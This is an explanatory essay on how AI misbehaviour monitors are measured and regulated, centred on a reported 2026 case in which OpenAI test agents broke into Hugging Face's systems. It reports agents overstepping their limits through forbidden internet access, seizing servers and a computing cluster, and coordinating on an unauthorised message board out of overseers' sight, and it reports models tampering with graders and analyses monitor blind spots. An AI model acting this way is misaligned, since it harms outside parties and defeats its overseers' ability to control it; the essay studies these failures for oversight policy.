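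Measuring a separate detection rate for each type of misbehaviour requires runs that people have checked and labelled. The research institute METR was already using monitors in its own evaluations when it built *MALT* (2025), a labelled dataset for testing whether they worked reliably. The dataset covers reward hacking and *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming), and includes confirmed harmless runs for measuring false alarms. Some of the misbehaviour arose naturally, and METR prompted the rest. Prompting makes it easier to collect enough examples of a rare type, but prompted misbehaviour may be easier or harder to detect than natural misbehaviour, so the two need separate detection rates.

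## What AI laws and developers require of incident detectors

In the United States, a baggage scanner must catch a minimum share of each category of explosive before the government will certify it. The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York set no minimum detection rate for the filters and monitors that AI companies use, either on average or for each type of incident. They do require companies to report certain incidents and, in some cases, to monitor their systems.

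### Duties to report and monitor

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a city's water supply. The European Commission's online edition of *Article 73* gives the deadlines for reporting serious incidents with these systems. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, summarises the reporting template for the most powerful of these models. California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most powerful models since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

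| Rule | Incidents to report | Deadline | Required detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | None |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | None |
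| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, other catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | None |

Each deadline starts only once the company knows about the incident. A company with a poor monitor can therefore comply by promptly reporting the few incidents it finds, while a company with a better monitor has more to report. If the public takes a large number of reports as a sign of an unsafe product, these rules could discourage good monitoring.

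The laws also classify incidents mainly by the harm they cause, whereas monitors detect behaviour, such as deception or sabotage. A monitor might barely distinguish sabotage of a power station from sabotage of an experiment, but only the first is likely to be a reportable incident. To set a minimum detection rate for each type of incident, a regulator would first need a list of behaviours that could lead to the harms in the law. California's category for deceptive models is the closest the laws come to listing such a behaviour.

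Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to a performance standard. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its provider must state that level in the instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions should also give the system's performance for specific groups of people where appropriate. Those figures would show a gap like the one in pulse oximeters. But neither article sets a minimum, and both apply to a detector only if the detector itself is high-risk. AI software that protects a water supply from contamination could qualify, but a chatbot's filter usually wouldn't.

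These requirements don't apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the July 2026 amendments, they start on December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

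The reporting duty started earlier, on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. The amendments didn't postpone it, but they did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear what providers have to report before December 2027.

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, but it sets no minimum share of problems that providers must find. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. These could call for separate results for each hazard type.

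The European Commission's guidance on reporting was due in August 2025, but the Commission was consulting on a draft until November 7 of that year. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* notes that under the draft, a malfunction can include misclassifications or a significant drop in accuracy. A detector that began to miss one type of hazard could be malfunctioning in the legal sense, but its provider would have to report this only if serious harm followed. The draft doesn't cover the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025).

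California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents. A company that promised in its framework to catch 90% of sabotage attempts would have to keep that promise, but the law doesn't require companies to set a detection standard.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and the agents were looking for a way to pass them. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to see what the models could do without them. It relied instead on security monitoring and on isolating the agents from the internet. In effect, it had accepted a gap in one layer of protection because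 it expected other layers to cover it.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the agents' first action was early on July 9 and their last was on the afternoon of July 13, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access, so detection took at most about four and a half days. According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out significant signals from its security records, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

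OpenAI had been seeing signs of trouble for weeks. The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert were not aware of the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to a test and to the message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop |
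| July 5 | Monitoring raised an alert after agents had overloaded an internal server | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, rebuilt it and let testing resume on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, and linked the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 |

OpenAI began stopping the tests 54 days after agents first got onto the internet without permission and six days after the agents' last action at Hugging Face. In the hours between the final alert and the shutdown, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

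The security tools did catch some of this activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On June 27, the tool worked and staff correctly identified the source, but they didn't think the activity was serious enough to stop the test. In the formula for risk reduction in process plants, that decision would lower the effectiveness of the response, $M$, rather than the detectors' coverage, $C$, so a minimum detection rate wouldn't have prevented it.

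OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, along with its actions, and these might have helped staff see what was happening. Before July, it had used them mainly on agents that write code inside the company and much less on research such as these tests. The agents in the tests sometimes wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that described its attack on an outside company as "arguably unauthorized".

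OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible but weak evidence about how the monitor would handle a new kind of incident. OpenAI improved the monitoring techniques in its review using what it learned from this incident, and it gives no false alarm rate with the claim. An earlier alert also might not have stopped the test, as the events of June 27 showed.

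Outsiders have checked only part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their investigation covered June 26 to July 13. The early signs in May and the alert on July 19 fall outside that period, so the public account of them comes mainly from OpenAI.

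The reporting deadlines would have made little difference here. If the EU template's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches applied, and OpenAI became aware of the breach on July 20, it had until July 25 to report, two weeks after the agents first took data from Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on July 21, before that deadline.

### What OpenAI has committed to

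After the incident, OpenAI set a goal of running its reasoning monitors on all workloads in which a model is connected to tools, which let it do things outside the conversation, such as run programs. A *workload* here means a body of computing work, such as a training run, a set of tests or the company's everyday coding. The monitors check for behaviour such as deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage, destructive actions and attempts to get around security controls.

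OpenAI also aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor identifies a concern. The most severe alerts go to staff on call day and night, who can stop the experiment. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

On June 27, staff let a test continue after working out where the alert came from. Under the new rule, they would have to show that the alert was false, not just identify its source. This change may matter as much as better monitors. Much still depends on which alerts count as severe, and OpenAI is still developing the severity levels.

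The plan extends to models that OpenAI doesn't intend to release, such as the one responsible for most of the intrusion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and EU rules, is narrower. It applies to released models, and only in some cases to models used internally. OpenAI (2026) published the framework on May 28, two days after agents in its research systems first got onto the internet without permission.

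None of these commitments includes a target detection rate. OpenAI promises to watch more activity and respond faster, but not to catch a stated share of sabotage attempts or of misbehaviour overall. It plans to test regularly whether its security controls work. If it published the results for each type of behaviour, outsiders could judge whether a blind spot remained.

OpenAI has also called for safety cases before frontier training runs, the ones that produce the most capable models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have historically used these structured arguments. A safety case for a training run would need evidence about the monitors, so it could naturally include detection rates and the number of tests behind them. But a company could argue from a high average detection rate, a minimum rate for each type of incident,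 or other safeguards, and requiring a safety case doesn't settle which of these arguments a regulator should accept.

### Watching everything and still missing a type

OpenAI's goal concerns *workload coverage*, the share of activity that a monitor watches. This differs from detection rates by type, which measure what the monitor catches in the activity it watches. Let $v_i$ be the share of events of type $i$ that occur in watched activity, and $d_i$ the monitor's detection rate for that type when it is watching. The company then detects a share $v_i d_i$ of all events of that type, and its average coverage is

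$$\sum_i w_i v_i d_i$$

Either factor can create a blind spot. If a company watches 90% of its activity but all the sabotage happens in the other 10%, it catches no sabotage, however good its monitor is. Watching everything raises $v_i$ to 1 for every type, but the monitor still misses any type it can't recognise.

Suppose a company's agents misbehave 1,000 times a year. Monitor X watches all activity and catches 90% of cheating, 80% of deception and no unauthorised coordination between agents. Monitor Y watches 80% of activity, spread evenly over the three types. Within that 80%, it catches 85% of cheating, 80% of deception and 75% of unauthorised coordination.

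| Type | Events | Caught by X | Caught by Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks | 700 | 630 | 476 |
| Deception | 250 | 200 | 160 |
| Unauthorised coordination | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 830 (83%) | 666 (67%) |

X has full workload coverage and the higher average, but it misses every case of coordination. If a missed case of coordination does more than about 6.5 times as much harm as any other miss, Y leaves less residual risk. If a company published only its workload coverage, outsiders could not find this out.

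Workload coverage still matters because a monitor catches nothing in activity it doesn't watch. A company that can't watch everything at once should start with the activity most likely to cause trouble. In the tests behind the Hugging Face intrusion, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Watching only the agents that worked on unsolved tasks would have covered most of the tasks discussed.

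OpenAI worked this out afterwards, but it could have known beforehand which tasks its models had never solved. A company could therefore watch agents more closely when they have been stuck for a long time. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

### Unknown and changing frequencies

OpenAI calls the intrusion the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. We can infer very little from one case about how often such events will happen, which favours requiring minimum detection coverage for each type of incident over an average across types.

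Frequencies can also change within a single training run. OpenAI looked for unauthorised communication between agents in a run that contributed to the model behind most of the intrusion. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. If a monitor caught minor cases well but serious ones badly, its residual risk would have grown during the run.

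Training can push misbehaviour into a monitor's blind spots. OpenAI plans to use more automated checks during training to discourage unsafe behaviour. Suppose training with Monitor X removed all the misbehaviour that X catches. That would leave 70 cases of cheating, 50 of deception and all 50 of coordination, so coordination would rise from 5% of misbehaviour to 29%. If X still caught the same share of each type, its average coverage would fall from 83% to 61%. It would probably fall further, because the remaining cases are the ones X tends to miss.

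Misbehaviour would have fallen from 1,000 cases to 170, so training with X would still be worthwhile. But the monitor's detection rate would no longer be the 83% measured before training. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping a separate monitor that they never use in training and testing it on each type of misbehaviour.

The case for a minimum would be stronger still if an AI system tried to avoid detection, because it could exploit a monitor's blind spot, just as a bomber could choose an explosive that a scanner is known to miss. OpenAI reports that some models altered their outputs or tried to erase records to mislead the programs that graded them. It found no case in which this changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, and little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers. This is some evidence that models try to avoid detection, but not yet good evidence that they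 look for and exploit gaps in monitors.

### Categories that are still changing

The lists of incident types that a minimum depends on are still new for AI. OpenAI acknowledges that agents can behave in new ways that don't fit existing categories of safety or security incident. One example is the message board, which one team saw in May and others came across in June, but the leaders who handled the July 5 alert didn't recognise its significance. A list written in April would probably have included data theft but might not have included agents leaving notes for one another on a shared server.

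Even established legal categories are hard to apply consistently. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that it is difficult to assess uniformly whether an incident is serious enough to report. If two companies judge seriousness differently, their detection rates for "serious incidents" aren't comparable.

This is a good reason not to write a long list into law, where changing it could take years, but a weaker reason to have no list at all. OpenAI's own list already includes sabotage, data theft and attempts to get around security controls, and a regulator could ask for a detection rate on each now. The list could then grow after incidents, as long as the regulator sets a date for testing the new types.

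Some detectors don't need a list of known types of incident. Hugging Face's system looked for unusual combinations of signals, and it worked against a kind of attacker that was new to the company. Such systems can cover part of what a list leaves out, but their detection rate for unknown types is hard to measure, and unusual activity is often harmless. A research company whose agents are always trying new things may find it especially hard to tell harmful activity from harmless activity.

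Testers also need enough independent examples, at least 29 to show 90% detection of one type. The Hugging Face intrusion left extensive records, but the agents shared discoveries and copied one another's methods. A monitor that recognised one method could catch hundreds of these runs and still miss the next group of agents, so the runs are closer to one test than to hundreds. Developers would have to stage more varied examples.

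### The burden of false alarms

Raising the detection rate for a type of behaviour that is hard to detect usually means accepting more false alarms. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and has a separate monitor for each of seven types of behaviour. If each monitor wrongly alerts the security team once in 10,000 tasks, the team gets 70 false alerts a day. If each alert takes 30 minutes to check, that adds up to 35 hours of work a day, so at least two people would have to be working at any time.

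To meet a minimum for the hardest type, the company might have to lower that monitor's threshold until it gave a false alert once in 1,000 tasks. The total would rise to 160 false alerts and 80 hours of checking a day. If a tenth of the alerts took more than 30 minutes to settle, staff would pause 16 harmless tasks a day instead of seven. These numbers are invented, but a minimum for one type could plausibly account for most of the team's work.

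This burden is easier to justify for some types than for others. OpenAI found that most cheating consists of finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a file. Catching 90% of such cases would take up a lot of attention and prevent little harm. Requiring minimum coverage of data theft or sabotage could prevent much more harm with the same number of alerts. Regulators could therefore set minimums only for severe types and judge monitors by their average coverage of the rest.

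AI developers can also tolerate more false alarms than airline crews or households with smoke alarms, because a false alert in an AI laboratory usually only delays an experiment. But staff who see many harmless alerts may come to expect a harmless explanation. Any minimum detection rate should therefore come with a limit on false alarms, and developers should test the response to alerts as well as the monitor.
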